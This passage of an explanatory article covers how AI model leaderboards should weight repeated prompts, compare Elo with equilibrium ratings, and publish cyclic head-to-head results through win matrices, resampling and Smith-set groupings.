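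Whether repeated prompts should count depends partly on the leaderboard's purpose. If thousands of people independently ask for help with spreadsheets, a leaderboard for the general public should give spreadsheets a lot of weight, but an equilibrium rating would ignore that demand. Ignoring repetition is right when one developer submits the same request thousands of times. The prompts look the same in both cases, so the leaderboard's operators have to control who submits them or state what population the weights represent.

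The choice of rating method also affects what developers build. In a second simulation, Liu and colleagues repeatedly added whichever new model would get the highest rating. With Elo, the models specialized in the skills most common among the prompts, while with equilibrium ratings they improved across a broader range of skills. Real developers have goals besides leaderboard rank, so the simulation shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength.

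### A procedure for publishing results

A leaderboard can report cyclic results without forcing them into a single order. The four-model matrix, with 100 prompts per pair, illustrates how this would work.

1. **Publish the whole win matrix.** Every pair should play on the same prompts, with the answers in both orders, and each entry should come with an interval. A's 60% against B has a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%, and its 55% against D has one from 45% to 65%.
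2. **Resample the prompts and count the cycles.** Draw 100 prompts at random with replacement, keep all the results for each drawn prompt together, and recompute the matrix. Do this many times. If the contests vary independently, the cycle between A, B and C appears in about 97% of the resampled matrices. A board with 20 models has 1,140 triples, so some cycles will look convincing by luck, and the total needs comparing with the total in simulated transitive data.
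3. **Rank models only where the order is stable.** All three leaders beat D in only 67% of the resampled matrices, so at this sample size the cycle is better established than D's last place. It takes about 380 prompts per pair before the interval for a 55% win rate excludes an even contest. The order should also survive the removal of any one entrant and the addition of a copy. With enough prompts, the defensible result here is a joint first place for A, B and C, followed by D.
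4. **Describe the top group.** A, B and C form the Smith set, so what they have in common is that each beats every model outside the group. A breakdown by type of prompt can then show where each one is strongest, as the LiveBench analysis did. A reader who currently uses D would see that C is the clearest improvement on it, while a reader who currently uses C would see that only B is preferred to it.
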